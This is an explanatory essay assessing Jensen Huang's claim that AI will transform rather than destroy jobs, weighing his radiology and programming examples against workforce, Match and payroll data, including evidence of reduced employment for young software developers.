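# Jensen Huang's claim that AI will transform jobs rather than destroy them

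## The saying that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI

Jensen Huang co-founded the American chipmaker Nvidia in 1993 and is its chief executive. His best-known contribution to the debate over AI and jobs is the saying that you won't lose your job to AI, you'll lose it to someone who uses AI. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and AI developers around the world use them to train and run their systems. Since 2023 Huang has argued in speeches and interviews that AI will change almost every job and eliminate some, and he has recently added that more people will be working after the change than before it. This puts him at odds with other heads of AI companies, notably Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has warned that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. Huang's most frequent examples are radiologists, followed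 by programmers.

Huang has a large stake in whether people take the saying seriously. Nvidia's market value touched $1 trillion within days of the 2023 speech in which he gave an early version of it, according to *Nvidia's CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work* (Shin, 2023). By May 2026 it had reached $5.36 trillion, the highest of any company, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Has a Surprising Message for Graduates* (Shibu, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 but still runs the company because the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (Xinhua, 2026).

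Huang is fairly open that Nvidia's fortunes are tied to how much people use AI. At Stanford in April 2026 he called the use of AI across the economy the most important condition for the industry's growth (The Singju Post, 2026). A month later, in the conversation published as the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), he said his greatest concern was that frightened Americans would not use AI at all. He also discussed Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and several companies that run data centres. On the All-In podcast he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI models process and their makers charge for. Nvidia's customers sell the AI that Huang tells people to use. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) notes that critics have asked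 whether his optimism comes from his position. His position doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

### How the wording developed

Huang gave the commencement address at National Taiwan University in Taipei on 27 May 2023. According to the transcript in *Nvidia founder and CEO Jensen Huang* (Lin, 2023), he told the graduates that AI would create jobs that had never existed before, such as data engineering, prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems), AI safety engineering and running "AI factories", his name for data centres that produce AI output. He then said, "Automated tasks will obsolete some jobs." He added that AI would certainly change every job, and that while some people worried that AI would take their jobs, "someone who is an expert with AI will." A second transcript, on the blog Interconnected, has the same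 wording for all these remarks. Huang's use of the saying began as a remark about competition, made shortly after he said that agile companies would use AI to strengthen their position and less agile ones would perish.

Others had said this before Huang. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, was arguing by 2019 that radiologists who use AI would replace radiologists who don't. The economist Richard Baldwin told a World Economic Forum audience in early May 2023, a few weeks before the Taipei speech, that somebody using AI, rather than AI itself, would take their jobs. There is no evidence that Huang took the line from either of them, and several people could have thought of it independently.

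Huang gave the saying its familiar form at the Milken Institute's conference in Los Angeles in May 2025, and called it common sense. According to the transcript of the institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), he said, "Some jobs will be lost, some jobs will be created," and added that every job would change. He told his listeners that AI itself would not take their jobs, but "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI."

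Fore (2025), in *Nvidia CEO reveals the person who will replace you thanks to AI*, quoted the contrast but left out the sentence about lost jobs. Fore also reported that Huang expected AI to put 30 to 40 million people back to work. But Huang was talking about a labour shortage, and he described these as workers "that otherwise the world doesn't have." Earlier in the talk he had described AI as an addition to the "digital workforce". He may well have meant that AI would do the work of people who aren't there, in which case the figure is not a forecast of human employment.

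Huang went further at an AI summit in Washington in July 2025. He said that some jobs would become obsolete and many would appear, but that the "one thing that we know for certain" was that people who don't use AI will lose their jobs to people who do. PC Gamer's *'You can't raw dog it' says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* has the full remark, including his view that no programmer of the future will keep up by typing alone. In October, at Nvidia's own Washington conference, the influencer Shira Lazar asked what he tells people who are scared of losing their jobs. In the exchange as TechRadar's *You're not going to lose your job to AI* (2025) quotes it, he repeated the saying without mentioning that some jobs would disappear, and advised, "engage with AI as fast as you can."

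Huang gave a softer version at the Stanford event of 9 April 2026, in reply to an objection from Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley, who shared the stage. Khanna had said that earlier technological revolutions brought long stretches of inequality and job loss for the most vulnerable, even where plenty of jobs came later. He had asked for workers to have ownership and bargaining rights while companies adopt AI. Huang agreed that bringing everybody along mattered most. He then said, in The Singju Post's transcript, "it is unlikely most people will lose a job to AI", and that most people would probably lose theirs to a person who uses it. Taken literally, that is a forecast that most people will lose their jobs, but he presumably meant most of the people who lose their jobs. He concluded that "we have to make sure that everybody uses AI." At Carnegie Mellon University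 in May, Shibu reported, he told graduates that "AI is not likely to replace you", though someone better at using it might.

So Huang presented the job loss as certain in 2025 but only probable by 2026. He also changed who would take the job, from an expert in 2023 to anybody who uses AI in 2025. In May 2026 he returned to the expert, telling the Milken Institute audience that a graduate who isn't an expert user of AI will not get a job ahead of one who is. He called this "a classic job dislocation". His concession that some jobs will disappear, which the slogan alone does not convey, has hardly changed. He made it in Taipei, at both Milken conferences and at the July summit. In May 2026 he gave the example of a restaurant receptionist whose phone AI now answers, though he described the receptionist as looking after customers instead.

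### What the line leaves open about the number of jobs

The saying combines three claims that need separate treatment. Huang predicts that people who don't use AI will lose out to those who do, which is a claim about displacement, the loss of work by particular people. He also advises people to learn to use AI. And many listeners will hear reassurance about net employment, the total number of jobs after losses and gains, because a job taken by another person still exists.

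That last inference doesn't hold. The number of jobs in any line of work is the amount produced divided by the amount each worker produces:

jobs = output ÷ output per worker

A hypothetical firm has ten workers who each make 10 units a week, 100 in all. AI doubles what each worker can make to 20.

| Units the firm can sell per week | Units per worker | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (unchanged) | 20 | 5 |
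| 200 (doubled) | 20 | 10 |
| 300 (tripled) | 20 | 15 |

The firm needs more than ten people only if output more than doubles. Suppose that sales stay at 100 and only five of the ten learn to use AI. Those five can make everything the firm sells, so the other five lose their jobs to people who use AI, as Huang said, and half the jobs no longer exist. If all ten had followed his advice, the firm would still have needed only five, so the advice can change who leaves without changing how many. If sales triple, the firm grows to fifteen people, but a worker who refuses to use AI may still lose their job to a new hire who uses it. The saying is true in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether employment will rise or fall.

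The effect on jobs depends on the demand response, meaning how much more people buy when a product becomes cheaper or quicker to make. If doubled productivity halves the price, customers have to buy twice as much, and so spend the same total as before, to keep the original ten workers employed.

At Stanford, Huang imagined that Nvidia needs a billion lines of code a year, which 10,000 people write now and 1,000 could write with AI. He called it a fundamental flaw to conclude that the other 9,000 are then unnecessary, because a billion lines was only what the staff had time for, and he dreams of writing a trillion. In his example, AI raises each programmer's output from 100,000 lines a year to a million, so Nvidia would have to want ten billion lines, ten times its old output, to need all 10,000 people. A trillion lines at that rate would take a million programmers, which nobody expects Nvidia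 to hire. If AI improved until each person could produce 100 million lines, 10,000 people would be enough for the whole trillion. Nvidia's ambition to write more code could therefore lead to a larger or smaller staff, depending on whether the amount of code it wants rises faster than the amount each person can produce.

Huang acknowledges that his optimism depends on demand. If the work people want done today were all that humanity would ever want, he said at the 2026 Milken conference, "then I'll concede", and automation would put more and more people out of work. But he expects wants to keep growing. Khanna accepts a good part of that argument. He reminded the Stanford audience that John Maynard Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week for his grandchildren's generation. Keynes was right about rising productivity, Khanna said, but people went on to want indoor plumbing, air travel and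 smartphones. Khanna objects that truck drivers or new graduates might be out of work in the years before the economy catches up. Growing wants in general don't guarantee demand for what any particular worker makes, and Huang's saying includes no timeframe.

### "True, but utterly useless"

The most thorough attack on the saying is *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* (2025) by the business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary, who calls the saying "True, but utterly useless". Choudary is criticising the line as it circulates on LinkedIn and conference panels, not Huang in particular. Choudary's main complaint is that the saying focuses on individual tasks, implying that people are safe if they use AI to do them better, when AI may reorganise the whole system in which those tasks had value.

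His best example is typists. They earned their living because an error could mean retyping a document from the start. When word processors arrived, the natural advice was to learn to use one. But word processors made editing so easy that everyone began to type for themselves, and typing stopped being a full-time occupation. In a sense the typists did lose their jobs to people using word processors, but becoming excellent with one would not have saved the occupation. Choudary makes a similar point about dockworkers, who worried about cranes while container shipping made entire ports, including Liverpool, irrelevant. Both cases are largely consistent with the saying's claim about displacement, but they seriously weaken the advice to learn the new tool.

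He also argues that workers can keep their jobs but earn less. He writes that streaming brought session musicians more recording work, but at rates that no longer justify the effort. He expects AI to lower pay by levelling skill. Once a tool lets average workers perform like very good ones, employers have less reason to pay the very good ones extra. He makes the same argument in CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, where less experienced workers match veterans. At the July 2025 summit, Huang praised AI as the greatest equaliser of any technology. The argument is awkward for him because equalising helps workers who are catching up but is less welcome to those whose salaries depended on being ahead.

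Choudary's evidence is historical analogy, and his essay also promotes his book. The analogies show that this pattern can occur, but not how often it will. Six Pixels' *Dangerous Assumptions In The AI Debate* goes further and asks whether people who get better at working with AI are training their own replacement. That is a fair question to put to an employer who records everything staff do with these tools, but it isn't evidence that this is happening.

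The saying is more convincing as career advice. Lance Ulanoff, TechRadar's columnist, granted that it can sound callous but defended it, advising people to try the main tools and learn what they do because someone who has done so may well take the job of someone who refused. A stronger argument is that no individual controls how demand responds, but whether the firm in the example ends up with five workers or fifteen, it would rather pay someone who makes 20 units than someone who makes 10 for the same wage. Learning the tools takes little effort and helps in both scenarios.

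Huang told his Milken audience in 2025 that all of them already knew how to program an AI, since it takes instructions in ordinary language. A skill that common gives a worker little advantage. It may keep someone from being the first to lose their job, but that protection weakens as colleagues catch up. Huang could answer that expertise still varies a great deal. He says the most sought-after engineers at Nvidia are those who know how to work with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. If that is right, the advantage comes from skill that takes effort to acquire, and "use AI" understates what the worker has to do.

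There is little evidence that workers who use AI are gaining at the expense of those who don't. Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI*, presents a survey by Writer, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses, as a sign that Huang's prediction is already coming true. In the survey, 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI. Workers who used AI were three times as likely as slow adopters to have had a promotion and a pay rise in the previous year. These results are consistent with Huang's claim, but the executives were only considering dismissals, and people who take up new tools early may have been promoted anyway. The survey also doesn't show that the promotions came at anyone else's expense. To test that, a researcher would have to follow similar workers from before they adopted AI and track what happened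 to the colleagues who didn't.

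## Radiologists as Huang's main example

Huang's slogan doesn't show whether employment will rise. To argue that it will, he relies on examples, most often radiology. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in X-rays, CT, MRI and other medical images. In 2016, one of the world's best-known AI researchers said that people should stop training them. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, and hospitals can't find enough.

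### The tasks of a job and its purpose

Huang set out his reasoning in No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (January 2026). He said that a job has both tasks and a purpose. A radiologist's task is to study scans, and the purpose is to diagnose disease. A lawyer reads and writes contracts to protect clients and resolve conflicts. Huang said he spends most of his day typing, and that he gets busier when AI takes over some of it because he can do more work. He concludes that a machine can take over a task without eliminating the job, because the purpose remains.

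Two months later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he made an exception, saying that you are very likely to be disrupted "if your job is the task". He mentioned a spectrum between the extremes but gave no test for placing a job on it. That matters because almost any job has a lasting purpose if described broadly enough. Offices still need clean documents, for example, but no longer employ typists. A lasting purpose protects an occupation only if its members are still the best people to serve it. The economist Gans and his co-authors reached that view of radiology in their book *Prediction Machines*. They expected people to keep choosing images and interpreting the machine's output, but left open whether those people would be radiologists or other specialists.

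Huang told Fridman that computer vision became better than humans at reading scans by about 2020, and that AI now drives every radiology platform. He argued that each scan therefore takes less time to study, so radiologists can study more of them and diagnose better. In his account, hospitals can then admit patients sooner and treat more of them, so they earn more and need more radiologists. In July 2026 he added that the patients are already waiting, because the backlog is "incredibly high", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

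The chain is plausible but can break in at least two places. First, extra scans bring in extra revenue only if the hospital is paid per scan, and a hospital on a fixed budget isn't. Second, hospitals need more radiologists only if the number of scans grows faster than the number each radiologist can handle.

### Hinton's prediction and his correction

The researcher was Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. *Is the Singularity Near*, a web page by a mostly retired radiologist, has the fullest wording of his remark. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better", but added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."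 Huang's retelling leaves out the ten years, which have also passed.

Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling at the time. He has since distinguished Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic reading from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on matters outside Hinton's expertise.

Hinton has corrected himself at least twice. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had overlooked that health care is "elastic", meaning that people have more scans when scans become cheaper to read. He said he had also misunderstood the job, because he had based his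 idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

Hinton now largely accepts Huang's account of why demand held up, but they differ about what comes next. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He told the interviewer he didn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings* reports him saying he underestimated the timeline by a factor of about three, which would move his predicted date to roughly 2031.

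### What the workforce figures show

Huang is right that the number of radiologists has grown. In the United States it rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, or about 1% a year, according to a study in the Journal of the American College of Radiology that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. This growth is a poor test of how AI affects the job because, by Huang's dating, computer vision overtook radiologists only near the end of that period. A second study in the same journal projects further growth of 25.7% to 40.3% by 2055, depending on whether training places keep expanding, so it is mainly a forecast of supply.

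More recent evidence comes from the training places that new doctors in the United States compete for each year in a process called the Match. The table combines the diagnostic radiology places that begin in the first or second year after medical school, using results from AuntMinnie (2026).

| Year | Places offered | Places filled | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 |
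| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 19 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 25 |

Hospitals offered almost 10% more places in 2026 than in 2022, which suggests they didn't think the profession was finished. Pay and vacancies are better evidence of current demand, because the number of qualified radiologists can't change quickly. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in Works in Progress in 2025, reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $520,000 that year, 48% more than in 2015, apparently not adjusted for inflation.

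Good current figures for scan volumes are harder to find. *Counting coins in the dark*, a study of medical students in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, describes a dramatic rise in the volume and complexity of examinations over a decade in which the workforce barely grew. Mousa's most useful figures come from the 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the change. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa writes that no radiologists were laid off. This is the closest thing to a precedent for Huang's argument, but it doesn't quite show that demand grew faster than productivity, because the 60% falls between the two Vancouver figures and comes from a different population.

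### How far AI has changed the work

Huang's weakest premise is that AI has already transformed radiology. He said in January that "100%" of radiology applications use it. That may be roughly true of the software on sale, but Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, though usage has probably risen since. In a 2025 survey, 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI reported a high degree of success.

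The tools Mousa describes are also narrow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most detect a single finding in a single type of image. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital. Radiologists interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports.

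Wide use of AI wouldn't prove that it makes radiologists more productive either. By 2010, clinicians were using an older kind of software to help them read about 74% of American mammograms. Researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics using such software carried out 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

Even perfect software would speed up only part of the job. Huang made the same point about computers to Fridman, saying that if computation is half of a workload, making it a million times faster only doubles the overall speed. A 2012 study of radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and patients, teaching, and reviewing orders for scans. If AI did all the interpreting and everything else took as long per scan as before,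 each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1 ÷ 0.64). Demand would have to grow by 56% to keep every radiologist employed, and American imaging grew by slightly more than that between 2000 and 2008.

This figure is an average from before the AI boom. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. For them, as for Hinton's former student, one task makes up nearly the whole job.

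### Why the number of radiologists grew

An ageing population and doctors' growing use of scans would have raised demand for radiologists even without AI. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) gives these as the reasons for the extra training places, and says that AI hasn't yet made the specialty substantially more productive. Huang says AI created the demand by making radiologists more productive. The timing is evidence against this, because the number of radiologists was already growing before these tools were common, and in 2024 about half the profession still didn't use them. AI may have added to demand in the last few years, but the workforce figures can't show that it did.

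Limited use of AI and rules on licensing and liability explain why the number of radiologists didn't fall. For most imaging software, the FDA requires a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the chart. It sets a much higher standard for software that works without a physician. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer's contract has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion".

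We can't determine from the data how much these rules matter compared with the shortcomings of the tools, because either would leave a doctor reading the scan. People in the field disagree. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists in any meaningful or scalable way. If Katz is right, many radiologists still have their jobs because of rules that legislators and regulators could change.

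Researchers could test Huang's explanation directly by comparing hospitals that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, and tracking scans per radiologist and hiring at each. If he is right, the early adopters should have hired more radiologists.

### Whether the warning scared students away

Huang told Fridman that the world now has a shortage of radiologists. He said the "alarmist warning went too far", scared people away from the profession, and "did harm."

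Surveys of medical students give him some support. In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, almost half of the students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI. The same paper cites a Canadian study in which AI had discouraged a sixth of the students who were interested in the field. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* surveyed 101 students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI, although about two thirds of all the respondents said they knew little about it. These surveys don't show that Hinton in particular discouraged the students, and their answers may not match the specialties they later apply for.

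The American application figures don't fit Huang's story well. The low point came in 2015, before Hinton spoke, when there were 1,141 applicants for 999 places, the fewest in 15 years, according to Shi (2015), in *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*. Diagnostic Imaging's *Are We Training Too Many Radiologists* reported worries about a sluggish job market. Interest then recovered throughout the period of the warning. The share of programmes that filled all their first-year places rose from 93.4% in 2016 to 100% in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018). Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, found that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, with no consistent trend afterwards.

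The number of training places limits how many radiologists the United States trains, and nearly all of those places were filled. Figures from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, add up to 9,248 places between 2018 and 2025, of which 105 (1.1%) went unfilled in the main round. Even if Hinton's warning had caused all 105 vacancies, it would have made almost no difference to the American shortage. The warning may have changed who became a radiologist, and it may have done more damage in other countries, where the evidence is mostly surveys.

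Huang would have a better case about the last three years. The number of applicants for diagnostic radiology has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, compared with only about 2% across all specialties. RT Medical reports that Francis Deng, a radiologist and former board member of the organisation that runs the Match, thinks uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason. But AI is far more capable now than it was in 2016, and these students may be reacting to that more than to anything Hinton said.

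### How far the example carries over

Gans thinks we can learn a lot about other jobs from radiology. It looked like the occupation most at risk from AI, so its survival should make us more confident that other jobs will survive too. But AI hasn't taken over most of the reading of scans, which makes this argument less convincing.

Radiologists have other advantages. People want many more scans when scans become quicker, reading them takes up less than half of a hospital radiologist's time, and a mistake can be serious enough that regulators and insurers insist on a doctor. Mousa expects many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs to resemble radiology in these respects, and offers content moderation as a contrast. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Machines now make 94% of those decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, though the number of human moderators may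 not have fallen by as much. A moderator needs no medical licence, judging posts is most of the job, and a platform has little reason to want more moderation because it has become cheaper.

The nearest figure for job losses is a Goldman Sachs estimate, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that AI was helping to eliminate a net 11,000 American jobs a month in the most affected industries, including marketing, graphic design and customer service. Hinton's own example of work for which demand is "not so elastic" is call centres, where he expects AI to replace all the workers. His interviewer replied that AI companies in customer service see human agents spending longer on each call, because software handles the password resets and leaves them the harder problems. Goldman's estimate combines several industries, so it can't show whether Hinton or his interviewer is right about call centres.

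## Programmers, from the advice about children to the claim of rising hiring

Huang blames Hinton for scaring students away from radiology, but in February 2024 many people thought Huang was scaring students away from programming. He has since argued that nobody should discourage young software engineers, because AI will lead companies to hire more of them.

### What Huang said in Dubai

Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, interviewed Huang at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024. Near the end he asked what people should learn and how they should educate their children. In the transcript published as Fireflies' *Full Interview*, Huang said that for 10 or 15 years almost everyone on a stage like that one would have called it vital for children to learn computer science and wanted everybody to learn to program. He thought it was "almost exactly the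 opposite". He said the industry's job was to create technology "such that nobody has to program", because people would instruct computers in ordinary language, and so "everybody in the world is now a programmer." A second transcript, Coconote's *Lecture Notes*, has the same wording.

Huang mentioned biology, education, manufacturing and farming as examples of areas where people who understand the problems can now use computing without being technologists. Several news reports said he was recommending these fields instead of programming, but he singled out a subject only when Al Olama asked what to study at university. He chose human biology, which he expected to become a field of engineering.

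"Almost exactly the opposite" is ambiguous. The opposite of "children must learn to program" could be that they needn't or that they shouldn't, and Huang's next sentence, about nobody having to program, fits the first reading much better. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code*, used the second, though the article more carefully described programming as no longer a vital skill. The article drew on a clip of about a minute that someone had posted on 24 February with a caption adding that AI will kill coding. Thubron's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's message to kids* kept closer to Huang's words, with a headline telling children that they "don't need to learn coding". NVIDIA itself did little to prevent the stronger reading, as its blog post about the event described the old advice to study computer science and added, "No longer."

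Huang clarified this advice a month later at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, when someone asked whether programming skills would stay relevant. According to TechSpot, he replied that people should learn all kinds of skills, and compared programming to juggling, playing the piano and calculus. He said programming was "not going to be essential for you to be a successful person", but that anyone who wanted to learn it should, "because we're hiring programmers."

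### Who answered him

John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game Doom, agreed with much of this. "'Coding' was never the source of value," he wrote on 26 February 2024, and he called problem solving the core skill. But he thought the discipline and precision of traditional programming would remain valuable in other work, even if they no longer kept beginners out. Carmack doesn't mention Huang in the passage TechSpot reproduces, though he posted it two days after the clip appeared.

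Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, was responding to the clip. He said he had heard for over 30 years that various things would kill coding, "yet we still don't have enough programmers." This is a fair answer to the caption, but Huang hadn't said that coding would die. Moorhead also compared AI to desktop publishing, which he said had put design in more people's hands. Huang could have made the same comparison. The blogger muratbuffalo (2024), in *The demise of coding is greatly exaggerated*, addressed Huang by name and raised the possibility that Nvidia's soaring valuation had gone to his head.

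A year later, Andrew Ng, who teaches computer science at Stanford and founded the online learning company Coursera, made the best-known attack on such advice. In *Learn the Language of Software*, a letter that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted that March, Ng predicted that discouraging people from programming because AI will automate it would come to be seen as "some of the worst career advice ever given." He argued that programming became easier when programmers moved from punch cards to keyboards in the 1960s, and that this made it a better time to start.

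Ng singles out a winner of both the Turing Award and a Nobel prize as his opponent, though people often read this as an answer to Huang. Hinton has both, but Ng quotes a 1960 sentence by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon about programming becoming extinct as an occupation. Ng came closer to naming Huang in an interview for NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, where he blamed "some senior business leaders", a description that fits Huang and several others. Ng and Huang agree that AI lets far more people make software, but Ng thinks those people should also learn to code, while Huang thinks it's optional.

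### How much people still need to program

TechSpot's writer objected in 2024 that ChatGPT had answered more than half the programming questions wrong in a Purdue University study, but that objection is now outdated. Google reported that AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic puts its own figure at 80%, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

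These shares measure who wrote the code, but a person may still have decided what it should do, corrected it and approved it. Google's developers review what the AI generates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved", and that the process as a whole is not accelerating significantly.

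Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) illustrate the human contribution in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. The three Google employees left the model to work unattended for 11 hours on a real product, looking for causes of slowness across nearly 800 files. The work cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40%. But people had written the prompts and rule files that guided the model, and when they reviewed its work in the morning, they accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. This is a company's demonstration of its own product, so the success rate probably isn't typical.

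Huang's Dubai forecast therefore looks right for someone who wants a simple program and is willing to describe it in English, but premature for large commercial software. A reviewer who had never learned to program would have had little basis for rejecting those four changes.

### The claim that companies will hire more engineers

By 2026 Huang was talking less about who needs to program and more about how many engineers companies will want. On the Fridman podcast he said the number of programmers might well increase. In the passage Lockwood quotes, he explained that this is because coding now means "simply specifying" what the computer should do. Under this definition, a shop owner who describes a stock-keeping program to an AI agent is a programmer, so the number of programmers could rise enormously without any company hiring another software engineer.

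Huang made the stronger claim about hiring on Bloomberg in June, when he said that the number of software engineers "is actually increasing" (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*). He asked why a company wouldn't want more engineers if one could generate $9 trillion of productive work, a figure Phillips reasonably treats as rhetoric. Huang also said that the effect would show up in the economy "somehow soon", which suggests that even he didn't think the existing figures settled the matter.

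He gave the fuller argument in July at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports him saying that companies have a huge backlog of ideas and ambitions, so if AI took over the programming, they could hire more engineers and attempt more. This applies his distinction between task and purpose to code. He describes his own staff in the same way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says his engineers would rather build agents than write code* covers an interview Nvidia published that month, in which he said that every one of his software engineers prefers building agents to writing Python, a common programming language.

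As with his billion lines of code, this leads to more hiring only if the work worth paying for grows faster than each engineer's output. A backlog of ideas differs somewhat from a backlog of patients, because many of the ideas are there because they were never worth much. Cheaper programming makes some of them worthwhile, but not all.

Huang said at Startup School that software engineering jobs are growing by 10% a year, according to 卜, in *英伟达差点破产后，黄仁勋悟出了创业最重要的一课*, a Chinese report with a translated transcript. The report gives no source, country or period for the figure. Growth of 10% a year would double the profession in a little over seven years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of 15% for software developers and testers over the decade from 2024 to 2034, or about 1.4% a year. Actual growth may differ from that projection, and Huang may have had a single good year in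 mind. But in the same answer he said that jobs for radiologists had grown by more than 20% in the past few years, much faster than the American figures to 2022 show. Relying on the 10% figure would be unwise until someone produces the data behind it.

Nvidia's own hiring is consistent with Huang's claim, but Nvidia is one of the least representative employers he could choose. According to its annual reports, it grew from about 29,600 employees in January 2024 to about 36,000 a year later, an increase of 22%. Its revenue more than doubled over the same year because of the demand for AI chips, and a company growing that fast would have taken on staff whatever tools its programmers used. The employee figures also cover all staff, including chip designers and salespeople, not just programmers.

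### What payroll records show about young developers

The most serious evidence against Huang concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. According to Silicon Canals, an earlier version of the study followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month from January 2021 to September 2025. The August 2026 version extends the data to June 2026. The economists group occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare employment in the more and less exposed groups within each age band, adjusting for shocks that affect a whole firm.

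They find no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy, in agreement with Huang. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people their age in less exposed jobs. The economists find no similar shortfall among experienced workers. The shortfall for young workers was 13% in the first version of August 2025, as Thompson reported in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, and 16% with data to September 2025.

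The 19% is the gap in employment between young workers in the more exposed occupations and those in the less exposed ones, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Suppose employment started at 100 in both groups and rose to 110 in the less exposed one. A gap of 19% would put the exposed group at about 89, a loss of roughly 11% of its jobs. If the less exposed group had instead grown to 125, the exposed group would be at 101, and its employment would not have fallen. Employment of young software developers did fall, by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the figure that Sivan takes from the first version.

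The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the economists work, now updates the employment figures by age every month. In the October 2026 update, it contrasts developers with stock clerks, whose employment trends differ little by age, and with home health aides, among whom employment has grown most for the youngest workers. The charts include only firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period. This makes the figures comparable over time but leaves out companies founded during that period, and some of the missing junior developers may have gone to new AI companies.

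Critics instead attribute the fall in entry-level hiring to the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of a hiring spree at technology companies. Some of the timing supports them. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and very few employers can have been using it to replace junior developers that winter, so AI can hardly explain any drop in those months. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that interest rates affect employment overall but don't appear to explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. Their adjustment for firm-level shocks supports this reply, because a firm that cuts staff of all ages equally won't produce a gap between young and old workers. The adjustment helps less if firms under pressure stop recruiting juniors first, as they often do.

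The newest data count against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap has kept widening since American rates began to fall in September 2024. Wladawsky-Berger also notes that entry-level employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate work, and held up or grew where they use it to assist workers. Neither point proves that AI caused the decline, but together they make AI the more likely cause of a good part of it.

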